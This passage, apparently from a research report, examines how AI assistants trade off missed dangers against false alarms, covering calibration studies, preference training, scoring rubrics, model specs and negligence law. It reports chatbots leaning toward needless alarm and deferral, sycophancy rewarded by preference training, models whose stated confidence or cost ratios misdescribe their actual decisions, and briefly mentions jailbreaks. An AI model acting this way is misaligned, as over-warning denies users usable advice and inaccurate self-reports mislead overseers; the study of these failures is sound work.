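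The researchers then raised the cost of each type of error. When the cost of a miss rises from twice to 20 times that of a false alarm, the model should lean further toward "high", and when the cost of a false alarm rises by the same amount, it should lean further toward "low". Only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording moved correctly in both directions, and these were the two larger models with the original wording, which compared "the cost of a false negative" with that of a false positive. Both models failed when the prompt instead called a missed diagnosis so many times "more serious than an unnecessary alert".

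In many of the failures, the models responded to a bigger number by moving the same way, whichever error the number described. Llama 3.1 70B's internal activity showed a similar pattern, with 68–94% of the response to bigger numbers common to both errors. With one of the alternative wordings, one model even leaned toward "low" when misses became more serious.

When the prompt didn't say how to weigh the two kinds of error, all four models leaned toward alarm. They labelled 88–98% of the women with diabetes as high risk, along with 51–72% of those without it. So a model can lean strongly one way by default and still lack a working way to adjust that lean. But the probes show only that the information was available, and Liu and colleagues didn't alter the models' internal activity to see whether the decisions changed. They also didn't test reasoning models, which did much better in the triage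 study.

### Why reasoning helps

To apply a fixed ratio between the harm of a missed danger and the harm of a false alarm, a model has to estimate the risk, work out the expected harm of each option and compare the two. It has to do all this in one pass through its network if it must reply with a single word, but when it can write out its reasoning, it can state the probability and the harms first and then work from them.

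Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested six small models, answering directly and working step by step, on 20 datasets covering subjects such as medicine, finance and equipment failure. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same reply, and the larger models did hardly better than the smaller ones. When the models worked step by step, that share fell to 5–8% for three of the more capable ones but was still 15–50% for the rest. Step-by-step reasoning seems to help only models that are good enough to carry out the steps.

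When the models answered directly, mentioning the payoffs also shifted their stated probabilities by roughly 16–24 percentage points more than random variation would explain. A parent who told such a model that missing an infection would be a catastrophe might get a different estimate of the infection's probability, although nothing about the child had changed.

The triage results fit this account. DeepSeek's models followed stated ratios with reasoning on but largely failed to with it off. GPT-5.4 hardly needed the extra reasoning steps, perhaps because a stronger model can compute more in one pass.

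Reasoning doesn't seem to make a model weigh the two errors consistently when the prompt leaves out their costs. In the four diagnostic tasks, a single set of costs explained 74.6% of GPT-5's ordinary decisions with high reasoning, compared with 82.2% with minimal reasoning. When the prompt supplied a probability, either the correct one or the model's own, high reasoning had the higher figure, at 99–100%. The many deferrals make the first comparison hard to interpret, but reasoning seems mainly to help a model use the quantities it has been given.

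Reasoning can also add variation. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for several probabilities after each one. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case came from differences between its lines of reasoning. Two parents who sent identical messages about equally ill children could therefore get opposite advice if the risk was near the threshold, even if the model's cost ratio never changed. Averaging the probabilities from several runs would reduce this problem but make the answer slower and more expensive.

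### Declining to answer when errors carry a penalty

An assistant can also respond to a high cost of error by admitting that it doesn't know. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with exam questions. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and abstaining scored zero. If c is the chance of being right, answering is worthwhile only when

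c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10 points the model should be at least 91% sure, and with a penalty of 100 it should be 99% sure.

The models kept answering nearly every question, even with penalties of up to 100 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%, so it should have declined most of the time once the penalty reached 10. For the ten models in the main comparison, between 12% and 62% of choices at these high penalties agreed with the model's stated confidence. Telling the models to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer changed very little.

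Wang and colleagues then had a simple program apply the formula to each model's stated confidence and withhold answers when the confidence was too low. This improved every model's score on the hardest questions, so the confidence figures held useful information that the models hadn't used. But the scores were still below zero, the score for never answering, because the models were far too confident and a correct rule can't fully make up for that.

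Thinking longer did not help DeepSeek V3.2, which followed its own confidence in 18.1% of cases in its ordinary mode and 11.9% in its thinking mode.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave models 1,000 factual questions with four answer options, and later repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. The researchers measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. This confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or subject did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence. By the formula above, a model would behave this way if a wrong answer lost about 3.3 times as much as a right one gained.

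They also tested whether confidence affects abstention in Gemma 3 27B. They found the pattern of internal activity that separated confident from unconfident answers, then strengthened or weakened it while the model worked. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they lowered its confidence and 7.0% of the time when they raised it. Most of this effect came from the change in confidence, and a smaller part came from a change in how the model used confidence to decide whether to answer. This is stronger evidence than Liu and colleagues had, because the intervention changed what the model did.

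The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Kumaran and colleagues warned their models that some questions might have no correct answer and advised them to be "safe" rather than "sorry", so the 77% threshold partly reflects the prompt. Their models could abstain by picking a numbered option, and in a later phase were told the required confidence. Wang and colleagues' models had to work out the required confidence from a penalty, an extra step in which they could make mistakes.

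Wording also had a large effect. When the prompt told Gemma 3 27B to abstain below a stated level of confidence, the model abstained less than 5% of the time until that level reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them the model abstained more than 80% of the time when the required confidence was 100%. A developer who had tried only the original prompt would have concluded that the model couldn't follow such a rule.

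Attempts to train models to abstain better have had mixed results. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, rewarded Qwen3-14B for declining questions it would get wrong, and found no consistent gain. They did better with a separate component that judged whether each answer was good enough to release. On one set of trivia questions, a filter based on the original model's confidence released answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The separate component released answers to 30.9%, of which 14.5% were wrong. On a second dataset, it still scored worse than never answering.

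These tests cover facts rather than dangers, and "I don't know" is different advice from "go to the hospital", but they are still relevant because an assistant that can't tell whether a rash is dangerous ought to admit it. They also show that caution in one task reveals little about caution in another. The models in the diagnostic study sometimes deferred on nearly every patient, while models given hard exam questions hardly ever declined to answer. GPT-5-mini, which was given both kinds of test, became more cautious about emergencies when a prompt made misses five times as bad, yet it kept guessing at exam questions when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 times the reward for a right one.

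### What coherence should require

A coherent adviser should give the harm of a missed danger the same weight relative to the harm of a false alarm whenever the same things are at stake, and should change that ratio only when the stakes change. A missed case of meningitis and a missed parking fine deserve different ratios, and so do a parent ten minutes from a hospital and one three hours away. Recent capable models come fairly close to this in emergency triage, where one ratio explains most of their decisions. No one has yet tested whether the same is true for scams or dangerous combinations of medicines.

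The ratio should also stay the same when the decision is reworded. Smolin and Wilder gave models the same decision as a probability threshold, as a pair of error costs, and as a bet. A threshold of 20% is equivalent to a miss being four times as bad as a false alarm, or to a bet that wins four points or loses one. Weaker models often demanded a higher probability when the decision was a bet, but the strongest models applied nearly the same threshold in all three forms. This is an improvement on the older models Liu and colleagues studied, which were inconsistent across paraphrases. However, Smolin and Wilder's result concerns the wording of instructions, while users mostly vary how they describe their symptoms. The previous section described changes in accuracy when patients wrote more emotionally, which suggests that consistency across symptom descriptions is harder to achieve.

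Models seem worst at reporting their ratio, meaning how heavily they weigh a missed danger against a false alarm. This evidence comes from the four older models in the diagnostic study, and the later triage study didn't repeat the test. If an assistant states its ratio, a user who disagrees with it can discount the advice, but if the stated ratio is wrong, she will correct for a policy the assistant doesn't follow.

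Capable models do adjust when someone states in numbers how bad each error would be, but they should also notice when nobody has. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues removed this information for one or both errors from their prompts and put irrelevant text in its place. When answering directly, their small models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11–43% of cases. Step-by-step reasoning helped the larger models, though none exceeded 87%. Fine-tuning on such cases improved all six models considerably. Most people who ask about a fever never mention how bad a wasted night would be for them, so a model that doesn't notice the omission will use its default.

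An assistant could meet all these requirements and still give terrible advice. If it consistently treated a needless trip as five times as bad as a missed infection, however the case was worded, and reported that ratio accurately, it would be coherent and would leave seriously ill children at home. Coherence gives doctors and patients a ratio they can examine and argue about. For now, a hospital that wants to know its assistant's ratio should run a few hundred cases through it, collect the probabilities and decisions separately, and fit the curve, rather than ask the assistant.

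## What preference training rewards

Fitting such a curve gives an assistant's cost ratio but doesn't show where the ratio came from. One likely source is preference training, in which people or other models choose the better of two replies to the same message and the developer trains the assistant to write more like the chosen ones. Each comparison normally records only which reply was chosen. An assistant that advises on dangers also has to weigh how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, and it isn't obvious that any number of these comparisons can teach it that.

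### How votes become rewards

In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a program that gives any reply a score. They then adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher, while keeping it fairly close to the model they started with. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model. Both methods usually assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. If replies A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

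share of raters who prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Under this formula, raters split evenly between two responses with equal rewards. If one response's reward is higher by 1, 73% of raters choose it, and if it is higher by 2.2, 90% do. Developers use the formula in reverse, so when 90% of raters choose one response, they infer that its reward is 2.2 higher than the other's.

The difference in reward therefore measures how reliably one reply wins, which may have little to do with how much is at stake. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) note that nearly everyone would prefer a reply without an obvious spelling mistake to the same reply with one, and accurate health information to dangerous medical advice. The formula treats the two improvements as equally important.

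Preference training can improve some replies at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test comparisons through a run of direct preference optimization (DPO) and found that the model fitted 27% of them worse at the end than at the start, although its average fit had improved. They also prove that no method that learns only from votes for one reply over another can always find the model its developer would most prefer, because the votes don't show which messages matter most.

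### One hundred parents, two replies

Suppose 100 parents send an assistant the same message about a feverish child. Ninety of the children have an ordinary virus, so a warning does each family 1 unit of harm. The other ten have a serious infection, so omitting the warning does each family 50 units of harm. The parents then vote for the reply they would rather have received.

| Reply | Votes if parents judge by their own outcome | Votes if parents judge beforehand, knowing the odds | Total cost of giving it to everyone |
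|---|---|---|---|
| "This can wait" | 90 | 0 | 500 |
| "Go now" | 10 | 100 | 90 |

Parents who vote after the illness has run its course prefer reassurance by 90 to 10. The formula therefore gives reassurance a reward 2.2 higher, and training pushes the assistant toward the reply that does more than five times as much harm. The vote would be the same if reassurance did 5,000 units of harm to each of the ten families. Reassurance wins until more than half of the children are seriously ill, so training on these votes gives a missed illness the same weight as a false alarm. That sets the threshold for a warning at a 50% chance of serious illness, instead of the 2% that follows from the true harm ratio of 50:1.

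Without the warning, parents who vote beforehand face a 10% chance of losing 50, or an average loss of 5. With it, they lose 0.9 on average, so they all choose the warning. Their children and values are the same as before, and only the timing of the question has changed.

Hired raters usually resemble the second group in that they read a message and two replies without learning what happened next. But they may not know that the risk is 10%, and they won't have to spend the night in a waiting room. Feedback from users is harder to classify. A parent who rates a reply at once may be rating how relieved she feels, but a week later she would know how things turned out. If the assistant missed a serious infection, she may never come back to rate the reply.

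Raters who know the odds can still disagree about the costs. If 60 out of 100 raters think a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm and 40 think it is 100 times as bad, the 60 will choose reassurance at a 10% risk, because their threshold for a warning is 16.7%. The average of all the ratios is 43:1, which would justify a warning at any risk above 2.3%. But a warning wins the vote only when most raters want one, so an assistant trained on votes over many messages with different levels of risk would learn a ratio close to the median rater's, 5:1. An assistant can therefore learn a cost ratio from preference data if raters judge before the outcome is known and have a fair idea of the odds, but a minority with much more to lose will have little effect on that ratio.

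### When the reward model can't see who is ill

The parents differ in whether their child has a serious infection, but the message doesn't include that fact. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This helps most users slightly but does great harm to the students who need the money.

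They prove that preference learning combines such divided votes by a rule called the Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against the other replies. Given unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks replies exactly in order of their Borda counts. This is the same as a majority vote when there are only two replies, but with more, the result also depends on which other replies are compared.

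For example, suppose the 100 parents also compare nine more drastic replies, such as advice to call an ambulance, and every parent prefers "go now" to all nine. The parents of healthy children still like reassurance best, and the parents of ill children like it least. Reassurance now wins 90% of the votes against each of its ten rivals. "Go now" wins only 10% against reassurance but 100% against the other nine, an average of 91%, so it ranks first even though no parent has changed their mind about how bad each mistake is. A developer could unintentionally shift an assistant toward alarm in this way by sampling many overwrought replies for raters to compare.

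Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned order still matches the average benefit of each reply if the hidden facts add the same kind of random variation to every reply. Warnings don't meet that condition, because the hidden infection changes the benefit of "go now" by 1 and the benefit of "this can wait" by 50. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefits from such votes, even with unlimited data. The Borda count tends to give extreme gains and losses too little weight, but they note that this could sometimes be useful, since a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

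Raters may also have a reason to lie, because under the Borda count a voter can sometimes do better by misreporting her preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and does what that person wants. Among the 100 parents who know their outcomes, this would give reassurance nine times in ten, at an average total cost of 459. The rule would still not account for how much each person stood to lose.

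### Whether hesitation reveals the stakes

So far everyone has voted for the reply that suits them, however little they care, but real people are less consistent. A parent who lost an evening to a false alarm might barely mind which reply she got and choose almost at random, while a parent whose child nearly died would almost always choose the reply that suits her. The votes would then contain some information about the stakes.

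If the parents of healthy children choose reassurance 52.5% of the time and the parents of ill children choose the warning 99.3% of the time, the warning wins 53 to 47. About 43 of its votes come from the first group and 10 from the second. These percentages come from applying the Bradley–Terry formula to each parent separately, with one unit of cost worth 0.1 in reward. If one unit is worth 0.5, the parents of healthy children choose reassurance 62% of the time and the warning loses 44 to 56. Hesitation among the parents of healthy children therefore helps the ill children only when those parents are close to indifferent.

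*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) works out how much benefit this kind of voting can lose. Distortion is the best average benefit a model could have achieved divided by the average benefit it does achieve, in the worst case. It depends on β, which describes how sharply people's choices respond to the stakes. If each user supplies one comparison, every training method has some population for which the distortion is at least about β/2. For the first set of parents, β is 5, so no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5.

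RLHF can do worse. When β is large, its worst case is at least about twice that minimum, and the gap can grow much larger when training has to keep the assistant close to the original model, as it normally does. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat in a vote, and it stays near the minimum under all these conditions. But with only two replies it picks the majority's favourite, so it wouldn't help the ten ill children if everyone voted consistently by outcome.

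### Asking raters how much it matters

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to get the better of two replies instead of the worse one. They collected these answers from five raters for more than 25,000 pairs of replies. If the 100 parents answered honestly after the event, 90 would pay 1 to avoid the warning and ten would pay 50 to receive it. The payments would average 4.1 in favour of the warning, so a reward model fitted to them would correctly score the warning higher.

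The raters said that naming an amount took about 6–10% longer than choosing a winner. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% lower squared error than one trained on votes. The comparison favours the first model, which was trained on the kind of answer being tested, but it does show that the amounts weren't just noise. Whitfill and Slocum also report better results on general tests of chatbot quality, but they didn't test warnings about danger.

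When preferences are measured in money, rich users can offer more than poor ones for the same protection. Whitfill and Slocum adjust for differences between raters by dividing each rater's amounts by how widely those amounts vary. That is reasonable for a hired rater who sees thousands of ordinary messages, but if some users rated only emergencies, it would shrink their large amounts to the same scale as everyone else's small ones. Also, a rater who doesn't recognise the signs of meningitis won't offer much for a reply that mentions them.

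### Pressure toward agreement and toward caution

These results concern what votes can record. They don't show whether preference training pushes an assistant toward or away from alarm in practice, where several pressures may work against each other.

Preference training may reward sycophancy, which means telling users what they seem to want to hear. Whitfill and Slocum cite studies in which preference-based scores rewarded flattery, length and polish, sometimes with factual errors left uncorrected. A parent who writes "I'm sure it's just a cold" might therefore get agreement when she needs a warning. The worry is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it in triage. In the ChatGPT Health test, comments that played symptoms down shifted the advice toward more urgent care almost as often as toward less urgent care. Sycophancy could also produce a false alarm if the assistant agrees with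 an anxious parent.

Safety training may have the opposite effect. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset of paired replies. For half of the pairs, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest reply, and for the other half, the less harmful one. The researchers then tested the models on ordinary requests and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

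| Comparisons used for training | Harmful reply preferred to safe one | Agreement with raters on which reply is more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, scored by the bad end of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness nearly always scored the safe reply higher, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance. An assistant trained on its scores would get little reward for being useful. Heavy safety training could plausibly lead to needless warnings too, although refusing a harmful request is a different task from telling a parent whether to drive to the hospital.

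The method in the last row learns a range of possible rewards for each reply instead of a single number, then scores the reply by a point near the bottom of the range, which only 1% of the rewards fall below. For the feverish child, it would favour the warning whenever the risk of infection was above 1%, assuming it had learned the range correctly. A developer who chose the 1% point would therefore in effect be choosing a cost ratio of 99:1. The ratio would be the same for a bladder infection as for meningitis, because the threshold depends on the point chosen and not on how bad the outcome is.

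OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record adjustments in both directions. In October 2025 the company trained GPT-5 Instant to detect signs of distress more accurately and to direct people to crisis services when appropriate. In March 2026 it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce unnecessary caveats and dead ends, and said the change reflected user feedback. Cutting caveats doesn't have to reduce the number of urgent warnings, and may make those warnings easier to notice.

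Tests of finished chatbots can't separate these pressures. All 15 chatbots in the psychiatric study leaned toward alarm, which could mean that safety training dominates or that the chatbots sensibly treat missed emergencies as worse than false alarms. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer chatbot in each of four model families, and the changes had no consistent direction. The share of emergencies caught rose by 7.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and 4.2 for Grok, fell by 3.6 for Gemini Pro and didn't change for GPT-5. Even a consistent trend would have been hard to interpret, because companies change much more than their preference data between versions.

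### A bias toward doing nothing

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which compared language models with 285 Americans on 22 problems. Thirteen of these were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models showed a stronger omission bias than the people, which means they more often endorsed doing nothing, even when acting would help more people. In a second study, with 474 participants, most models also leaned toward answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

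The researchers then compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, while the original pretrained model and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. Fine-tuning in itself therefore doesn't seem to produce the biases, and the behaviour a company trains for probably matters. Maier told Dolan that asking people how good a reply seems isn't enough to detect such problems.

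This comparison still doesn't isolate preference training. Turning a pretrained model into a chatbot usually also involves training on example conversations, and either step could be responsible. The comparison also covers only one model family. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* gives another reason for caution. It presents preliminary evidence that a different decision bias, favouring options that did well relative to their alternatives, can appear without any fine-tuning or human feedback.

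Small changes to a prompt can also alter a language model's moral judgements. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" affected the answers, and concluded that earlier findings could not be upheld. Cheung and colleagues' result is more reliable than those earlier findings, because they tested logically equivalent versions of each dilemma and still found the biases.

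The effect of an omission bias on advice about danger is hard to predict because it depends on whether doing nothing is safe. The bias would lead to missed dangers when a parent is deciding whether to drive to the hospital, but it would favor the safe choice when someone is deciding whether to send money to an online romantic partner. A tendency to say "no" would be even less predictable, because the advice would change with the wording of the question. "Should I take her in tonight?" would tend to get a reassuring answer, and "Can this wait until morning?" an alarming one. Chatbots often send people to doctors unnecessarily, so either the bias is weak in medical questions or something else outweighs it. Asking models both versions of the question about the same child would be an easy way to find out.

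### Points and rules that developers write down

Developers don't have to rely on votes alone. A scoring guide can state outright that one mistake is worse than another. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes how this works in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. Each conversation has its own list of criteria, worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive criteria reward correct or helpful behaviour, and negative ones penalise misinformation and harmful suggestions. The score is

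points earned / sum of all positive points available

Doctors write the criteria. If a reply loses 10 points for missing a danger and 1 for a needless warning, the ratio of the penalties is 10:1. But a reply that wrongly reassures a parent may lose 10 points for the reassurance and also fail to earn 10 for telling her to go in. That would make the ratio 20:1, and further criteria could raise it.

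Dividing each conversation's score by the points available can cancel the difference in penalties, though. If a missed emergency loses 20 of the 40 available points in one conversation and a false alarm loses 5 of 10 in another, each mistake loses half the available points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that every conversation counts equally in the overall average, so the 4:1 ratio in points becomes 1:1 in the result.

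Scoring methods also differ in how they treat negative scores. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* raises any score below zero to zero, so a very dangerous reply scores no worse than a useless one. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* lets individual conversations score below zero and applies the limit only to the average, so the dangerous reply still counts against the model. A developer who picked models by the first method would penalize the worst misses less.

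Even HealthBench's raw points don't measure how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. Doctors who give 10 points for sending the patient to hospital may think the danger is likely, or that it is unlikely but terrible. The points combine the odds of harm with its severity, much as parents' votes do when they judge before knowing the outcome. HealthBench is also a test, so it affects an assistant's caution only to the extent that developers train or select models by its scores.

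OpenAI's written rules are less numerical. Its Model Spec is a long public document about how its assistants should act, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) admits that its general goals are "too broad to dictate specific actions" in complex cases where they may conflict. It relies instead on a chain of command, which ranks rules and instructions by authority. Nobody can override the highest-ranked rules in any conversation, but developers or users can override some of the others.

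A ranking settles which rule wins when two apply, but an assistant also needs to know when a rule applies. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm" among the rules of an earlier version. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for teenage users under which the model should prioritise prevention and early intervention when "credible risks" arise. "Imminent" and "credible" have to serve as the threshold for a warning. A model could arguably follow the rule whether it counted every fever as a credible risk and warned everyone, or waited for a child to lose consciousness and warned almost nobody.

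OpenAI's notes on its updates to the Spec, the latest from August 2026, contain no ratio of the harm from a missed danger to the harm from a false alarm, and no probability at which to warn. The August update clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which could help when a parent has already decided that a child only has a cold. A single ratio for every hazard would be a mistake, but raters and users would learn much more about the intended trade-off from a few worked cases with stated odds than from an adjective.

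### Training on the decision rule itself

A developer who does have a ratio in mind can train a model to apply it. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues did this with the six small models that had contradicted their own stated probabilities in a quarter to a half of direct decisions. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce a target answer, so no rater had to choose the better of two replies.

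For each case, the target answer gave the model's own probability estimate from the evidence alone, averaged over five tries, and the action with the lower expected loss. If a model estimated a 30% chance that a student would drop out, and needless support was counted as a tenth as bad as a preventable dropout, the target was 30% and "intervene". The training taught models to act on their estimates and to keep them steady when the stakes changed, but it didn't correct the estimates themselves.

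After this training, all six models contradicted themselves less often. The improvement carried over well to new subjects but less well to new ways of describing the costs. When training left out one type of description, such as bets and trades, models that answered directly still chose wrongly in 16–43% of those cases. Three of the more capable models, trained to write out the calculation, got fewer than 2% of decisions wrong on familiar types of description. On unfamiliar types, some of them did worse than they had with step-by-step prompting and no training. A model could therefore pass a developer's tests and still choose wrongly when a parent describes the cost of a wasted night in words unlike those used in training.

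The researchers also trained models to name any missing cost and to decide only when none was missing. After this training, when answering directly, one model correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in 85% of cases, and the other five did so in at least 93%. Before training, no model did so in more than 43%. But when every cost was present, models trained for both jobs still made the wrong choice 12–27% of the time. The best arrangement used one model to check for missing costs and another to do the calculation. It handled 88–99% of cases correctly from start to finish for five of the six models.

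The prompts in this study either stated how bad a missed danger and a false alarm would be or deliberately left this out, so nobody had to decide how bad a missed danger is. A parent's message about a fever will usually state neither. An assistant built this way would have to question nearly every parent before giving advice, unless its developer had given it a default ratio for weighing the two errors.

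## Who is held responsible for a missed danger and for a false alarm

A developer choosing a default ratio must consider its own losses as well as its users'. A parent whose child dies after false reassurance may sue, but one who spends a night in a waiting room because of a false alarm almost certainly won't. If the developer sets the ratio with lawsuits in mind, its assistant may warn far more readily than users want. Negligence law doesn't have to produce this result, since its best-known test is nearly the same as the warning threshold.

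### A barge in New York harbour

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier, struck a tanker whose propeller holed her, and sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs could have kept her afloat, but the man in charge of her had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak. In the Second Circuit's *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He wrote that the answer depends on the probability of an accident (P), the harm it would do (L) and the burden of preventing it (B). Someone who omits a precaution is liable if

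B < P × L

Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, because crews were constantly moving barges in a hurry and an accident was easy to foresee. The owner therefore had to bear part of the loss. But Hand also considered the burden of keeping a man aboard. He wrote that the barge must not be the man's "prison", and he left open whether anyone had to stay at night.

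Dividing by L gives P > B/L, which is the warning threshold in another form. Suppose the burden of a hospital trip is 1 unit, whether or not the child is ill, and the loss from an untreated infection is 20 units. Under Hand's formula, the family should make the trip when the risk is above 5%. The earlier formula gives the same threshold, 1/(1 + 19), because a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 19 units more than a timely trip.

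A court that applied this test perfectly wouldn't push an adviser to warn too often. If the evidence put a child's risk at 3%, reassuring her parent wasn't negligent, even if she turned out to have meningitis. But jurors hear about the case only after the child has been harmed, and they may not believe that the risk ever looked so small. If they would wrongly blame the adviser in a quarter of such cases, the adviser can protect itself by sending every child with a 3% risk to hospital, at the families' expense. The test also makes people liable for taking too little care, so an adviser that recommends a precaution whose burden exceeds P × L normally owes no damages.

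### Warnings that look free in hindsight

Manufacturers have a similar duty. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* is a 1998 summary of the law that many American courts consult. Under Section 2(c), a product is defective if reasonable warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and their absence leaves the product "not reasonably safe". According to the official commentary, warnings about obvious risks can distract people from less obvious ones. But adding a warning to a label costs the manufacturer almost nothing, so it is usually easy to argue that the manufacturer should have included it.

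Judge Stephen Williams explained what is wrong with that argument in *Eugene A. Cotton, Appellant, v. Buckeye Gas Products Company* (1988). Cotton was tending propane heaters on a Virginia building site when gas escaped from used cylinders and caught fire, burning him severely. Investigators found 35 cylinders with their valves open. The labels warned that the gas was flammable, but Cotton said they should also have told him that it could explode, that he should close the valves on used cylinders, that he needed ventilation, and that cylinders he thought empty might still leak.

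A jury sided with Cotton, but the trial judge overrode the verdict and the appeal court agreed. Williams wrote that after an accident, a warning about it looks "virtually cost free". The main drawback of adding warnings is the time and effort they take to read, and each added item "dilutes the punch of every other item". Cotton therefore had to compare the real label with one that covered every danger equally worth mentioning, not just his four.

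The same test would help a developer whose assistant left one rare danger out of an otherwise sensible answer, but developers can't rely on it. Cotton also lost because he already knew that propane burns, had ignored an instruction to close the valves, and worked for an employer the supplier could expect to train him. Williams discussed cases in which other courts had let juries find a warning inadequate. In one, a smoker's cigarette ignited the fumes from her nail polish, although the bottle said not to use it near fire.

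Williams also did not need to consider the burden of following a warning, since closing a valve takes seconds. Following an assistant's advice to go to hospital can take a whole night, which strengthens the case for counting the burden of extra warnings.

### The adviser's private ratio

The ratio that suits an adviser depends on how much of each harm it has to bear:

private ratio = user's ratio × (adviser's share of the harm from misses) / (adviser's share of the harm from false alarms)

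Suppose users think a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, so they want a warning when the risk is above about 9%. Lawsuits make the developer bear 20% of the harm from misses, while losing annoyed customers makes it bear only 2% of the harm from false alarms. For the developer, a miss is then 100 times as bad as a false alarm, so it does best to warn when the risk is above about 1%. Users whose risk is between 1% and 9% get a warning they wouldn't have chosen.

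Users who know this have good reason to discount the warnings. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out the logic in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an adviser knows something the listener doesn't, can say anything without penalty, and wants a somewhat different action from the one that is best for the listener. The listener allows for this, so the adviser can convey only a rough category, which becomes rougher as their interests diverge.

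In their best-known example, the true level of danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The listener wants to match it exactly, and the adviser wants a response that is 0.1 higher. The most informative arrangement then has only two messages. The adviser says "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. A listener who hears "high" responds at 0.65, the middle of that range, which is too little if the danger is 0.9 and too much if it is 0.35. If the adviser wanted a response at least 0.25 higher, its messages would convey no information.

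The same thing can happen with fevers. Suppose 1,000 parents each ask about a child with a fever. The risk of serious infection is 0.5% for 600 of the children, 3% for 300 and 20% for 100, and only the assistant can tell which child is in which group. A false alarm does a family 1 unit of harm and a miss does 10.

| Ratio the assistant uses | Parents who hear "go now" | Needless trips | Missed infections | Total cost to families |
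|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents' 10:1 | Go | 80 | 12 | 200 |
| Its private 100:1 | Go | 371 | 3 | 401 |
| Its private 100:1 | Stay at home | 0 | 32 | 320 |

An assistant using its private ratio warns the parents of 400 children, of whom 100 have a 20% risk of serious illness and 300 have a 3% risk. In total, 29 of the children are seriously ill, so the average risk is 7.25%. This is below the parents' threshold, so they do better to ignore the warning, but then the 100 children at higher risk stay at home too. Stronger wording can't fix this, because if a phrase such as "this is really urgent" persuaded the parents of those 100 children, the assistant would have a reason to use it for the other 300 as well.

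Real parents don't know an assistant's private ratio and won't do this calculation, and the evidence that false alarms make people respond less is mixed. Crawford and Sobel also assume that the adviser cares what the listener does. A developer worried about lawsuits may care more about having proof that its assistant gave a warning. An ignored warning still serves that purpose, so losing users' attention may not be enough to make the developer raise the assistant's threshold for warning.

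### Doctors who can't be sued

Doctors have worked under legal pressure for decades. Defensive medicine means changing a patient's care to reduce the doctor's legal risk. *Internal Medicine Residents and the Practice of Defensive Medicine* divides it into assurance (investigating low-risk patients more than they need) and avoidance (staying away from high-risk patients).

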